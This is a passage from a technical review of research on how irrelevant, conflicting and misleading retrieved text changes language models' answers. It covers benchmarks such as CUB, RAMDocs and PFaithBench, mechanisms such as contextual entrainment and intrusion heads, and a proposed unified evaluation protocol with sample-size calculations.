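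A tester therefore can't find the risky questions with one model and reuse the list for another. Even training the same model further may change the list. The correlation between the base version of a Gemma model and the version trained for chat was 0.01.

The model's uncertainty is a slightly better guide. Zhang and colleagues measured it as s(1 − s), where s is the accuracy on a question without the text, so it is largest when the model is right half the time. Uncertainty had a correlation of 0.21 with the squared per-question change, about half the maximum of roughly 0.43 that measurement noise allowed. It had almost no correlation with the direction of the change.

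Part of such a link could be arithmetic, since a probability of 50% has more room to move than one of 98%. They therefore repeated the analysis with log-odds, which stretch out probabilities near 0 and 100%, and got 0.21 again. Getting mixed answers to a repeated question is some reason to expect irrelevant text to affect the answer, but it doesn't show whether the text will help or hurt.

### Kind and length of text

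Zhang and colleagues also tried random pieces of real words, web pages, and 20 earlier questions with answers from the same dataset. All three changed answers. The earlier questions caused the most instability, probably because they looked most like the task. But no kind of text was the worst on every measure. Pseudo-words had the most severe tail on MMLU-Pro and the mildest on SimpleQA.

The questions affected by different kinds of irrelevant text overlapped only partly. The average correlation between two kinds of text was 0.37 on MMLU-Pro and 0.24 on SimpleQA, so a model that keeps its answer with one irrelevant text may still change it with another.

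Ten tokens of pseudo-words were enough to produce some instability, and longer texts generally produced more. However, gpt-5.5's worst tail stopped growing after 100 tokens, while gpt-5.4's kept growing up to 10,000. Length also changed which questions were affected. For gpt-5.4, the correlation between the effects of 10 and 100 tokens was 0.59, but between 10 and 10,000 tokens it was only 0.08.

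The position of the text probably also matters. *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains* (2025) reports that meaningless tokens between the general instructions and the question improved a model's scores on mathematics problems. The same tokens placed at the end of the input reduced accuracy to zero because the model just repeated them. This improvement fits the gains Zhang and colleagues found on some questions, since their text also came before the question.

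### Reasoning helps, up to a point

Asking gpt-4.1 to think step by step before answering made it much steadier:

| Dataset | Instability | Instability, step by step | Worst tail | Worst tail, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 4.3% | 1.3% | 19.7% | 6.4% |
| GPQA | 5.6% | 2.3% | 22.7% | 3.7% |
| HLE | 1.0% | 0.8% | 5.4% | 4.8% |
| SimpleQA | 3.1% | 1.7% | 11.8% | 7.6% |

The benefit was smaller on SimpleQA than on MMLU-Pro and GPQA, presumably because thinking longer helps less when the model can't quite recall a fact. For gpt-5.4, going from no reasoning to low effort sharply reduced both measures and nearly closed the gap with gpt-5.5. Going from medium to high effort did not reduce the worst tail for either model. At high effort, gpt-5.4 made almost no arithmetic errors on the affected questions, but it still sometimes solved the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule.

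Irrelevant text can also affect the reasoning itself. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that models wrote shorter chains of reasoning for the same problem when irrelevant material came with it. The researchers read the chains and found no sign of confusion. The model briefly mentioned the extra material and dismissed it. A tester who looks for distraction by reading the reasoning could easily miss this effect.

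The shortening seems to depend on the model. In Zhang and colleagues' tests at high effort, gpt-oss-120b's reasoning shrank from 2,041 to 1,631 tokens on average, while gpt-5.4's grew from 486 to 536. Lee and colleagues found that reasoning got longer as distractors became more similar to the question, so the content of the text probably matters too.

### Instability during training

To find where the instability comes from, Zhang and colleagues tested saved versions of the open model OLMo-3 7B from different points in its training, using 1,000 tokens of pseudo-words and 500 questions from MMLU. Instability and the ability to answer the questions both appeared gradually as the model learned from its main collection of text. Later training on example conversations changed accuracy only modestly but made the model substantially less stable. The next stage, training on preferences between pairs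 of responses, raised both accuracy and instability.

Two other open models showed the same pattern:

| Model | Accuracy | Instability | Worst tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, plain | 72.5% | 3.7% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, after chat training | 73.8% | 6.3% | 21.3% |
| Gemma 4 12B, plain | 58.5% | 6.7% | 24.5% |
| Gemma 4 12B, after chat training | 78.5% | 8.4% | 40.7% |

Gemma gained 20 points of accuracy and became less stable, which is awkward for the idea that consistency follows from accuracy.

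Part of the increase may have a less worrying explanation. For these models, the researchers used the probability of the correct option instead of repeated answers. If chat training makes a model more confident, that probability shifts further when the model's top two options swap places, say from 95% to 5% instead of from 55% to 45%. Instability would then rise even if no more answers changed. Counting how often the top option changed would separate the two explanations.

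Instability also varied with the training data. When the same partly trained OLMo-3 was trained further on a mixture heavy in question-answer material, its instability was 6.5%, compared with 5.2% for a mixture heavy in mathematics and code. The final mixture, which balanced the two more evenly, gave the highest instability, 6.9%. Because there was only one model per mixture, these differences are only a hint that the choice of data matters.

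### How far the results reach

Low instability scores on HLE are hard to interpret as stability. gpt-4.1 got only 3.8% of the HLE questions right without the text and 3.6% with it, so it had few right answers to lose. Instability obeys the same limits as F, so it could not have exceeded 7.4% for this model. The actual value was 1.0%, compared with 4.3% on MMLU-Pro.

Few users will paste in 10,000 tokens of gibberish, but it is useful in an experiment because any change it causes must come from something other than the meaning of the text. Real documents can do more damage, and they can also lower average accuracy. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), the technical report on a language model of that name, describes a test in which related documents without the answer lowered scores on factual questions by 30 to 40%. Training on examples with irrelevant text reduced the drop to 10%. The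 prompt may have contributed to the drop, since it also contained four worked examples whose documents did include the answers. These could have taught the model to take its answer from the text even when the answer wasn't there.

Zhang and colleagues also record only whether an answer is right, so they don't count a change from one wrong answer to another. When Dutta and colleagues included such changes, their count of flips rose by 43% on MMLU and by 19% on HellaSwag, another multiple-choice set.

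Ning and Li (2026), in *Same Agent, Different Answers*, compared the answers themselves. They kept the model, prompt and search method of a RAG system fixed and enlarged the collection it searched from one part of a web archive to all seven. The system answered 400 questions from Natural Questions twice with each collection, which gives 800 before-and-after comparisons:

| Change after the enlargement | Comparisons | Share |
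|---|---|---|
| From matching the reference answer to not matching | 46 | 5.75% |
| From not matching to matching | 34 | 4.25% |
| From one non-matching answer to a different one | 155 | 19.4% |

Exact match fell by only 1.5 points, the difference between the first two rows. The third row can't affect it at all.

Some of these changes are ordinary randomness. Two answers from the same collection differed in meaning 10.9% of the time, compared with 21.1% for two answers from different collections, so enlarging the collection accounts for about 10 percentage points.

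Exact match probably exaggerated some changes and hid others. If about 21% of the comparisons differed in meaning and 19.4% were changes between non-matching answers, less than 2% is left for the 80 comparisons in the first two rows. Most of those 80 were therefore probably the same answer in different words, with only one of the two wordings matching the reference. Another 40 questions had one settled answer before the enlargement and a different one after it. Exact match missed the change in 35 of them because none of their answers matched the reference.

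Not all of these changes are faults, because the new documents were not chosen to be irrelevant. When asked who plays Jill Bigelow in the television series *Line of Duty*, the system twice said it didn't know when it searched the small collection, and twice correctly named Polly Walker when it searched the large one.

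## The trade-off between following relevant text and ignoring irrelevant text

Reducing the influence of all supplied text can stop irrelevant text from changing a model's answers, but the model may then also miss the passage that contains the answer.

### Seven techniques and three kinds of text

Hagström and colleagues built CUB to look for such side effects. They took 11 models, from GPT-2 XL to GPT-4.1, and seven techniques for changing how a model uses its text, and ran each technique on the models that allow it. Every model received gold texts (which support the correct answer), conflicting texts and irrelevant texts, one at a time. The questions came from three datasets:

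- **CounterFact** has unfinished sentences such as "The White Stripes originated in", each with a one-sentence text.
- **Natural Questions** pairs its searches with Wikipedia paragraphs. The irrelevant text is another paragraph from the same page, picked by a ranking model for its closeness to the question.
- **DRUID** has claims to fact-check against evidence from the web.

CUB scores each answer 1 or 0. With a gold or conflicting text, an answer scores 1 if the text supports it, and CUB averages the gold and conflicting scores to measure faithfulness. With an irrelevant text, an answer scores 1 if it matches the model's answer with no text, so what Hagström and colleagues call robustness is no-context consistency.

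Two of the techniques push in opposite directions. PH3 +context works on attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the input to another. It suppresses the heads that draw on memory, which leaves the text with more influence. ACD (adaptive contrastive decoding) computes the probabilities for the next word twice, with and without the text, and blends the two using weights based on their entropy. It is meant to limit the damage from irrelevant text. These are the scores for Qwen2.5 7B, in per cent, with three other rows for comparison:

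| Technique | CounterFact: conflicting | CounterFact: irrelevant | Natural Questions: conflicting | Natural Questions: irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0 | 79.0 | 65.6 | 25.3 |
| PH3 +context | 96.3 | 16.7 | 63.6 | 25.3 |
| ACD | 2.3 | 92.7 | 59.9 | 41.9 |
| Selected prompt | 97.8 | 81.3 | 66.5 | 31.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 47.4 | 85.0 | 68.8 | 41.7 |

On CounterFact, PH3 +context made the model follow almost every conflicting text, but also change its answer in response to almost every irrelevant one. ACD had the opposite effects. On Natural Questions, ACD's effects were the same but weaker, and PH3 +context had no effect on this model.

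Hagström and colleagues describe the gains on Natural Questions and DRUID, averaged over models and all three kinds of text, as close to zero. That is fair for most techniques, but the individual scores vary more than it suggests. On Natural Questions, the average change runs from about −6 points for PH3 +memory, the reverse of PH3 +context, to about +4 points for a multi-agent set-up, in which one copy of the model judges whether the text is relevant, another checks the answer against it, and the model then corrects itself. Fine-tuning gained only 2 points on average, but it improved all five base models, by 2 to 13 points, and lowered the scores of all three models that had already been trained to follow instructions.

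The DRUID average is not a good measure of this trade-off because only about 17 of DRUID's 4,302 texts (0.4%) are irrelevant. The average therefore almost entirely reflects performance on relevant text.

### The best compromises

Since no technique won everywhere, Hagström and colleagues looked for pairs of model and technique that no other pair beats on both measures at once. On Natural Questions they list four:

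| Model and technique | Faithfulness | No-context consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B, fine-tuning | 74.22% | 46.28% |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct, ACD | 67.66% | 57.35% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, ACD | 65.88% | 57.59% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, multi-agent | 59.14% | 73.32% |

Moving from the first pair to the last lowers faithfulness by 15 points and raises consistency by 27 points. The model changes as well as the technique, so the technique alone may not explain these differences.

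The list also seems to leave out the commercial models. GPT-4.1 with the multi-agent set-up had a consistency of 76.0% and a faithfulness of about 64%, both higher than the last pair's. Its faithfulness score is the average of 82.0% with gold texts and 45.7% with conflicting ones. The small Qwen model scored 52.2% with conflicting texts, so GPT-4.1's lead in faithfulness comes entirely from the gold texts.

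For 244 of the Wikipedia paragraphs labeled irrelevant, or about 14%, at least five of nine models switched to the correct answer after seeing the paragraph. Some of these paragraphs probably contained the answer. Models lost consistency points for using them to correct an answer and gained points for keeping a wrong one, so part of the measured trade-off comes from labeling errors.

### Why synthetic conflicts inflated the scores

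Several techniques looked far better on CounterFact than on the more realistic datasets. A selected prompt raised the share of conflicting CounterFact texts that GPT-4.1 mini followed from 2.6% to 100%. On Natural Questions, the model's selected prompt lowered the corresponding score from 54.7% to 47.0%.

Much of the improvement on CounterFact came from making up for a poor default prompt. That prompt followed earlier research and contained only the text and the unfinished sentence, whereas the default prompts for the other two datasets included instructions and worked examples. Hagström and colleagues therefore wonder whether some techniques only help when the prompt is bad. They also write that prompting, PH3 +context and fine-tuning all brought imperfect models close to 100% on these conflicts. Their scores support this for prompting, which reached at least 92% on every model, but not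 for fine-tuning, which left Qwen2.5 32B Instruct at 18.0%.

The texts also contain unusually little supporting detail. A single sentence stating that the White Stripes originated in Bristol gives no evidence against what a model learned in training. Hagström and colleagues suspect that this is why larger models, which retain learned facts more strongly, often did worse on CounterFact when no technique was applied.

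The irrelevant sentences are just as artificial. In one example, the text stated that the manga *Tsubasa: Reservoir Chronicle* was created in Denmark, and Qwen2.5 7B changed its answer on the White Stripes from "Detroit" to "Michigan". The score was 0, although the band comes from Detroit, Michigan.

The strength of a model's memory seems to account for some of the trade-off, because a model is less likely to change an answer it holds firmly, whether or not the text is relevant. Hagström and colleagues measured this strength as the probability of the model's top answer with no text. On CounterFact, without any technique applied, it had a correlation of 0.35 with the score on irrelevant texts and −0.44 with the score on conflicting ones.

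### Systems that trust the whole passage

CUB's texts are either relevant or irrelevant, but a retrieved passage can contain a useful sentence and a misleading one side by side. Ru and colleagues covered this case with RAGCHECKER's claim-by-claim scores. Of their two search methods, E5-Mistral, which compares embeddings, did better than BM25, which matches keywords. With E5-Mistral, their four language models scored as follows:

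| Model | Faithfulness | Relevant noise sensitivity | Context utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 92.9% | 28.9% | 60.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 95.9% | 31.7% | 57.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 92.7% | 33.5% | 55.0% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 95.2% | 36.5% | 55.2% |

Mixtral took more of its claims from the retrieved texts than GPT-4 did, but it used less of the useful material and repeated more that was wrong or unwanted. Of the three open models, it best fits Ru and colleagues' description of faithful models that trust the text blindly. Llama 3 70B was the most faithful of the four but repeated less unwanted material than the other two open models, so greater faithfulness didn't always come with greater sensitivity to noise.

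E5-Mistral found 83.5% of the claims in the reference answers, compared with 74.0% for BM25. This better search made all four models more faithful, but it also raised their relevant noise sensitivity by 1.3 to 2.7 points. Some of that rise may occur because, when better search brings in more text, some wrong claims that a model would have made anyway are counted as noise sensitivity instead of hallucination. GPT-4's hallucination rate fell from 8.7% to 5.7%, which more than offset the rise in noise sensitivity, so a slightly larger share of its claims was correct.

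Ru and colleagues also tested a prompt that told the model to be faithful, use the relevant information and avoid the noise. Context utilisation rose from 59.2% to 63.7% and faithfulness from 92.2% to 93.6%, but noise sensitivity also rose, from 35.4% to 38.1%. They advise developers to decide which of the three matters most for their users.

### The pull of words in the text

One possible cause of the trade-off is what Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) call contextual entrainment. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, they found that a language model becomes more likely to produce any word that has already appeared in its input, even a random one.

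They measured it with logits, the raw scores that a model gives to every possible next token before it turns them into probabilities. For a token t, the shift is

Δₜ = logit(t | text) − logit(t | no text).

If "Japan is in Asia" comes before "Greece is located on the continent of", the logit of "Asia" rises. The word "Asia" alone has the same effect. In tests of GPT-2 XL and four Llama models with related facts, unrelated facts and random words, the logit of the word from the text rose every time, and its probability often grew 10 to 100 times.

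This pull could produce a trade-off because it doesn't depend on whether the text is relevant. It draws the model towards "Atwood" when the edited report names Atwood, and towards any name that happens to appear in the profile of a tomato grower. Weakening it would help the model ignore the irrelevant profile but make it less likely to follow the edited report.

The pull also depends partly on what the text says. False statements had a stronger effect than true ones, even when they were about a different subject from the question. Related facts could also help. Llama 3.1 8B favoured words such as "love" and "football" after "In Argentina, people speak the language of", until the prompt included a sentence about the language of Russia, which showed what kind of answer was wanted.

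Niu and colleagues then searched Llama 3.1 8B for the attention heads responsible and found 36 of 1,024 for questions about capital cities. An unrelated capital ranked about 1,757th on average among the possible next tokens without the text, and about 38th when the text mentioned it. Switching off the 36 heads moved it back to about 1,290th, with little harm to the model's other abilities. Each type of question involved a different set of heads, so switching them off is not yet a general remedy.

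The correct capital had an average rank of 1.00 in all of these conditions, so the distracting word rose in the ranking but did not reach first place. Entrainment can make an error more likely, but the model will not necessarily output a word whose logit has risen.

### Larger models and two kinds of pull

*Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured the same shifts in seven Cerebras-GPT models with 111 million to 13 billion parameters. This time, the false statements directly contradicted the correct answer. For example, "The capital of Germany is Munich" came before a question about Germany's capital. The shift toward the false answer fell from 9.69 in the smallest model to 2.30 in the largest, while the shift toward a random word, such as "Calculator", rose from 0.82 to 1.97.

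A logit shift of x multiplies a token's odds by eˣ relative to any token whose logit stays the same. This factor grew from about 2 to about 7 for the random word and shrank from about 16,000 to about 10 for the false answer.

Both trends roughly follow a power law, E(N) = a × Nᵇ, where N is the number of parameters. The exponent b was −0.33 for false statements and +0.22 for random words. It was +0.09 for true but unrelated sentences, so their effect also grew with model size, but more slowly. The Pythia models showed the same pattern. Kukreja and colleagues suggest that larger models are better both at copying patterns from their input and at filtering out statements that clash with what they know. A meaningless word makes no claim that could clash with this knowledge, so only the copying affects the output.

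Whether the first trend is an improvement depends on the old dispute over which answer counts as correct. Kukreja and colleagues treat the false statement as misinformation, so its weaker influence on larger models is good. If the statement is instead treated as an update, the larger models have become both less faithful to relevant text and worse at ignoring irrelevant text.

These are small base models that were not trained to follow instructions, so the curves can't confidently be extended to current systems. The random words were also unlikely to become answers. In the models that Niu and colleagues tested, a distracting word typically started with a probability of 0.001 or less, so a sevenfold increase would leave it below 1%.

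### Why the right answer loses support

Entrainment can't fully explain the changed answers. The pseudo-words in Zhang and colleagues' test turned right answers into wrong ones, even though they were not plausible answers to any question. Some other effect must also have made the right answer less likely, or made a wrong answer that never appeared in the text more likely.

In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) looked for that missing part in five base models, four of them with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. In their running example, the sentence "Computers are useful" lowers the logit of "Berlin" as the capital of Germany by 1.1, although it doesn't mention a city. They traced some of this drop to a small group of "intrusion heads", which shift part of their attention to irrelevant text when it is present. The heads add some content from that text, but the logit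 of "Berlin" falls mainly because they pass on less from the question.

These heads are largely separate from the ones that retrieve an answer from a helpful text, and none of the twenty strongest were known entrainment heads. If a single mechanism controlled the influence of all text, a model could not reduce the influence of irrelevant text without also reducing that of relevant text.

The researchers compared a broad intervention with a narrow one. The broad intervention replaced the output of all the attention heads in the middle of the model with what it would have been without the text. This recovered 41 to 90% of the logit the correct answer had lost, but it also removed 45 to 87% of the benefit of a helpful text. The narrow intervention only stopped about ten intrusion heads from reading the text when the model was about to answer. Across four tasks, this recovered 57% of the accuracy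 lost to distractors, and on simple factual questions it largely preserved the benefit of helpful text. Blocking twenty heads, including some that also retrieve answers, reduced the recovery to 31%.

The narrow block doesn't detect whether a text is relevant, and someone still has to mark which part of the input it applies to. The helpful texts in these tests also stated the correct answer. A model with the block might keep using such texts while following conflicting ones less often.

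### Is the trade-off necessary?

A model that always judged relevance correctly could score 100% on both measures, unlike the two crude policies described earlier. The definitions therefore don't require a trade-off, although Hagström and colleagues call it fundamental.

To see how classification errors create a trade-off, suppose a model first classifies a text as relevant or irrelevant. If it classifies the text as relevant, it gives the text's answer. Otherwise, it answers from memory. Let s be the share of conflicting texts that it correctly classifies as relevant, and let t be the share of irrelevant texts that it classifies as irrelevant. Its faithfulness is then s, and its no-context consistency is t.

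If the model guesses, calling a share p of all texts relevant, then s = p and t = 1 − p. The two scores then always add up to 100%, so raising one lowers the other by the same amount. The sum rises, up to a maximum of 200%, as the model gets better at telling relevant text from irrelevant text. It therefore helps to distinguish a technique that improves this ability from one that only makes the model follow more text, relevant or not.

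For Qwen2.5 7B on CounterFact, the sum is 115 with no technique and 113 with PH3 +context, which bought its faithfulness at almost exactly the going rate. With the selected prompt it is 179. On Natural Questions it rises from 91 to 111 with fine-tuning. (Real models also make mistakes that have nothing to do with relevance, which is how a sum can be below 100.)

In CUB's results on Natural Questions, six combinations of model and technique each improved the scores on gold, conflicting and irrelevant texts. Fine-tuning did so for GPT-2 XL, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen2.5 32B, the selected prompt did so for Qwen2.5 1.5B and 7B, and ACD did so for Qwen2.5 1.5B. All six involved base models, not models trained to follow instructions, so some of the gains may come from teaching a base model how to answer questions at all. Even so, the results show that a model can get better at following relevant text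 without getting worse at ignoring irrelevant text.

The relevance judgements in the multi-agent set-up suggest where models go wrong. On Natural Questions, GPT-4.1 judged 95% of gold texts and 83% of conflicting texts relevant, but it recognised only 47% of the irrelevant texts, which came from the same page and were often close to the topic. On CounterFact, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct recognised nearly all the irrelevant texts but judged only 11% of the conflicting texts relevant. Models often reasoned that a text was irrelevant because it contradicted their stored knowledge, even when instructed to ignore that knowledge. A model that treats false text as irrelevant can't both follow relevant text and ignore irrelevant text, however the developer adjusts its trust in the text.

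*FIDES* (2026) describes a method that uses signals inside the model to try to distinguish relevant from irrelevant text. It strengthens the text's influence when the signals indicate a direct conflict with the model's memory and holds back when they are weak. The paper tested Llama 3 8B on PopQA, a set of factual questions, using ordinary retrieval results and a mixture with 50% random irrelevant documents injected. Accuracy was lower with the mixture by 5.7 points for the paper's method, 12.8 points for ordinary RAG, and 14.1 points for CAD, an older method that strengthens the text's influence without first checking for a conflict. Random documents are fairly easy to recognise as irrelevant, so same-topic passages would be a harder test.

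### Conflicting and distracting texts together

Hagström and colleagues designed CUB to supply one text at a time because the influences of several documents are hard to separate. A search usually returns several documents, which may include a correct one, a false one and one on another subject. The model then has to choose between texts as well as between the texts and its memory.

A single misleading document can still sharply reduce the accuracy of newer models. *DRNOISE* (2026) tested research agents, which search for documents and combine what they find, before and after adding one such document to the evidence. In four models that did well on the clean evidence, accuracy fell by 66.0 to 87.7 percentage points. GPT-5.4 fell from 81.7% to 15.7%, and DeepSeek V4 Flash fell to 1.0%. Depending on the model, agents switched to the false value in the added document on 72.6 to 98.1% of the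 tasks they had solved with clean evidence.

The agent framework made some difference. An agent built on MiroFlow started lower, at 70.0%, but fell only to 22.0%. A fifth model, Qwen3-32B, lost fewer points than the others only because it had solved 13.0% of the tasks to begin with.

A system that always picks one document and gives its answer fails when a question has several correct answers. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025) built the dataset RAMDocs to include both questions with several correct answers and documents with incorrect ones. For example, someone who asks when Michael Jordan was born may mean the basketball player (1963) or the professor (1956), so a good answer gives both dates. If another document says that the basketball player was born in 1998, the answer should leave that date out.

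RAMDocs has 500 such questions, with an average of 2.2 valid answers and 5.5 documents each. About 3.8 of the documents support a valid answer, and the other 1.7 contain false information or noise. The number of documents supporting each valid answer varies, so a majority vote would often drop a correct answer that only one document supports. The best ordinary system, using Llama 3.3 70B, scored only 32.6% on exact match.

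Wang and colleagues propose giving each document to a separate copy of the model. The copies answer independently, then debate over several rounds, and another copy combines the results. This keeps a single document from being outweighed by the others in the first round. On existing tests, the method outperformed strong RAG methods by up to 11.4 points on questions with several valid answers and by up to 15.8 points on questions with false documents. It also helped on RAMDocs, but a large gap remained, particularly when there was more misinformation or the support for the valid answers was more uneven.

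Removing suspicious documents involves much the same trade-off as the earlier one with attention, since stricter filtering removes more false text but also more good text. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (2026) tested how models including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro find conflicts in RAMDocs. Models that judged the whole set of snippets at once tended to throw out too much, including useful evidence. Locating the conflicts step by step reduced this problem.

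*Sieve and Sage* puts a small classifier, the Sieve, before the language model to check whether a set of documents mixes good evidence with conflicting, negated or otherwise misleading material. If so, the system declines to answer. Otherwise a larger model, the Sage, answers from the documents or reports that they don't contain enough information. On a set of medical questions, the system gave 140 wrong answers, compared with 319 for an existing system that can also decline. But it also attempted slightly fewer of the answerable questions (86.2% against 91.4%) and got slightly fewer of those attempts right (46.0% against 50.9%).

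Declining to answer is cautious when one of the documents contains the answer. The researchers therefore tried to recover answers from the rejected sets by removing each of the five documents in turn and running the Sieve again. On 113 rejected sets from one dataset, accuracy rose from 24.7% to 86.7%. The 24.7% is hard to interpret because a system that declines gives no answer to score, but 86.7% is high enough to make the method interesting.

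The method may work less well on documents that weren't made for the experiment. The researchers created the misleading documents themselves and marked those that contradict the original answer as the ones to remove. But if one document names Ernaux and another names Atwood, removing either makes the set consistent, so consistency alone can't show which to remove.

Sometimes a model shouldn't discard any document, because the evidence doesn't settle the question. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with TANGLE, a benchmark for assistants that keep notes about a user. "Memory" here means those notes, which the model receives as text, not parametric knowledge. The notes might record that the user likes different ways of communicating in different situations, while the request doesn't indicate which situation applies. A good response points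 out the conflict and either asks a clarifying question or gives conditional advice.

To measure the effect of distractors, the researchers added zero, two, four or six notes to each of 60 cases. The notes covered the same area of the user's life but were irrelevant to the conflict. Five models responded, and two other models graded the responses out of 20. The average score fell from 13.26 to 12.63 with GPT-5.4 as the judge and from 13.35 to 12.48 with Claude Opus 4.7.

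The decline was small but steady, and it affected some skills more than others. GPT-5.4 graded each skill from 0 to 4, and its score for noticing the conflict fell from 3.36 to 3.27, while its score for asking a useful question about the conflict fell from 1.74 to 1.54. With Opus as the judge, the score for noticing fell by slightly more points than the score for asking, but still by a smaller percentage.

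All 60 cases contained a conflict, so the experiment can't show whether conflict makes distractors more harmful. Calculating the interaction, as with the 2024 scores, would require testing the same distractors in cases where the notes agree as well.

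## What a unified benchmark would have to measure

Matched cases are needed both to measure the effect of distractors and to study how any two of the properties relate. For the latter, a tester has to measure both properties on the same questions. The protocol below is this reference's own synthesis of the studies described so far, and nobody has run it as a whole.

### The protocol, step by step

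1. **Choose 500 questions** about the world at large, each with a short answer. Every question must make sense without its text, and no two should share a document.
2. **Write five wordings** of each question, and have people check that all five mean the same.
3. **Prepare the texts.** Each question needs one original text, four distractors, four edited texts with different new answers, and four irrelevant texts. Two of the distractors go before the main text and two after it. Some of the noise should be on the topic of the question and some not.
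4. **Set up six conditions** by crossing the kinds of text with the presence of a distractor, as in the table below.
5. **Tell the model how reliable the text is.** Every prompt with a text contains the same sentence, for example that the source is current and well maintained. For the conflicting texts, a second run replaces it with a warning that nobody has checked the source.
6. **Collect 20 answers** per question and condition, four for each wording. Where a text has four versions, each wording gets each version once.
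7. **Keep every answer in full and label it** as the original answer, the text's new answer, some other answer or a refusal. A separate mark records whether the answer mentions a conflict.

| Kind of text | Without a distractor | With a distractor |
|---|---|---|
| Original | O | D |
| Conflicting | C | B |
| Irrelevant | R | – |
| None | N | – |

The two empty cells make little sense as conditions, since adding a distractor to an irrelevant text only makes it longer, and a distractor on its own is an irrelevant text. Condition B has to reuse the edits from C and the distractors from D, or the measured interaction would partly reflect differences in the material.

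*Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives a good reason for using the same questions throughout. Most earlier tests used different questions for different kinds of text, so a gap between two scores could come from the questions or the texts. The paper's benchmark, PFaithBench, gives a model each question twice, once with a text that contains the answer and once with a slightly altered text that lacks it. The model should answer the first time and abstain the second.

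Averaging over such pairs discards information. On questions that require several facts, Llama 3.2 3B abstained 23.9% of the time when the text contained the answer, and answered 37.4% of the time when it didn't. If the two kinds of error were independent across questions, the model would make both decisions correctly on 47.6% of them. It did so on only 42.2%, so it tended to abstain on particular questions whatever the text contained.

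PFaithBench also trained models to answer or abstain. When the answerable and unanswerable examples came from different sources, the models could learn to recognise the source instead of checking the text. A benchmark built from mismatched datasets would let a model pass the same way.

### What it would cost

With 500 questions, six conditions and 20 answers per question in each condition, the protocol requires 60,000 responses per model. Running conditions C and B again with the warning adds 20,000. This is a lot, but *The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026) used about as many in its main test, with 40 answers to each of 1,690 questions, or 67,600 per model. Yang and colleagues needed only 10,500 per model for RAGStress because they took one answer per question and condition.

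Whether 20 answers are worth the money depends on what the tester wants to know. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of questions n needed to detect a difference δ between two models:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

For the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, z₁ + z₂ is 2.80. K is the number of answers per question, and σ² is the variance among a model's answers to the same question. ω² is the variance across questions of the true difference between the models. Averaging more answers shrinks the σ² terms but does not change ω².

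Miller's example arrives at 969 questions for a difference of three points, and concludes that new tests should have at least 1,000. There is a slip in it, though. The example assumes that each model's chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 100%, with a correlation of 0.5 between the two models. That makes ω² 1/12, not the 1/9 in the paper, so 727 questions would do. Under the same assumptions, with σ² = 1/6, the smallest detectable differences are:

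| Questions | Answers per question | Responses per condition | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 8.1 points |
| 500 | 4 | 2,000 | 5.1 points |
| 500 | 20 | 10,000 | 4.0 points |
| 2,500 | 4 | 10,000 | 2.3 points |

For estimating average accuracy, then, the money is better spent on more questions than on repeated answers, which are for measuring changes on single questions. If a model has an even chance of answering a question correctly, its score on that question typically differs by about 27 points between two batches of four answers, roughly twice as much as between batches of twenty. A tester who cares only about averages could cut the protocol to four answers and 12,000 responses, but would lose the worst tail and most of the information about flips.

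If a model answers multiple-choice questions without reasoning and reveals its probabilities, Miller recommends using the probability of the correct option as the score, which takes less computation and removes the variance among answers. Miller advises against lowering the temperature. In the example with evenly spread difficulty, a temperature of zero turns every true/false question into a certain success or a certain failure, which triples the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4. It also means testing the model at a setting that users may not have. Rabanser and colleagues did use a temperature of zero where they could, and acknowledge that this may make their agents look more reliable than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy.

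### What to report

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Noise robustness | Accuracy in O minus accuracy in D |
| Faithfulness | Share of answers in C that match the edited text, on known questions |
| No-context consistency | Agreement between answers in N and R, next to agreement among repeats |
| Paraphrase consistency | Agreement between wordings, next to agreement among repeats of one wording |
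| Flips | Gains and losses on single questions, listed separately |
| Worst tail | Average loss on the 50 worst-hit questions, minus the noise floor |
| Interaction | (B − C) − (D − O), and the same comparison in shares |
| Abstentions | Share of refusals in each condition |

The repeats provide the baseline for both kinds of consistency. Suppose a model gives these answers on the 2022 Nobel Prize:

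| Condition | Ernaux | Murakami |
|---|---|---|
| No text | 14 | 6 |
| Irrelevant text | 8 | 12 |

A randomly chosen answer from the top row matches one from the bottom row with probability 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 46%. That looks like very poor consistency. But two different answers from the top row match only 56% of the time, and two from the bottom row 49%. The average is about 53%, so the irrelevant text accounts for only about seven points of the disagreement. (With several irrelevant texts, the bottom row also includes differences between the texts, so the top row is the cleaner baseline.)

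To report results by prior knowledge, the tester should use ten of the 20 answers without text to grade how well the model knows each fact, and the other ten as the baseline for measuring the effect of irrelevant text. If a question gets 20 right answers partly by luck, the next batch will probably contain fewer, and a tester who used all 20 for both purposes would wrongly attribute the drop to the text. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang first found a correlation of 0.66, on the log-odds scale, between a model's uncertainty about a question and the size of the change in its answers. When they used separate answers for the two quantities, the correlation fell to 0.21.

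A unified benchmark needs to report abstentions separately because they can be mistaken for answers from memory. On PFaithBench questions that the supplied text answered, Qwen3-8B with reasoning off abstained 13.9% of the time when the text contained ordinary facts and 45.8% of the time when it was counterfactual. Many of its failures to follow the counterfactual texts were therefore abstentions, not answers from memory, and a faithfulness score alone would not distinguish the two.

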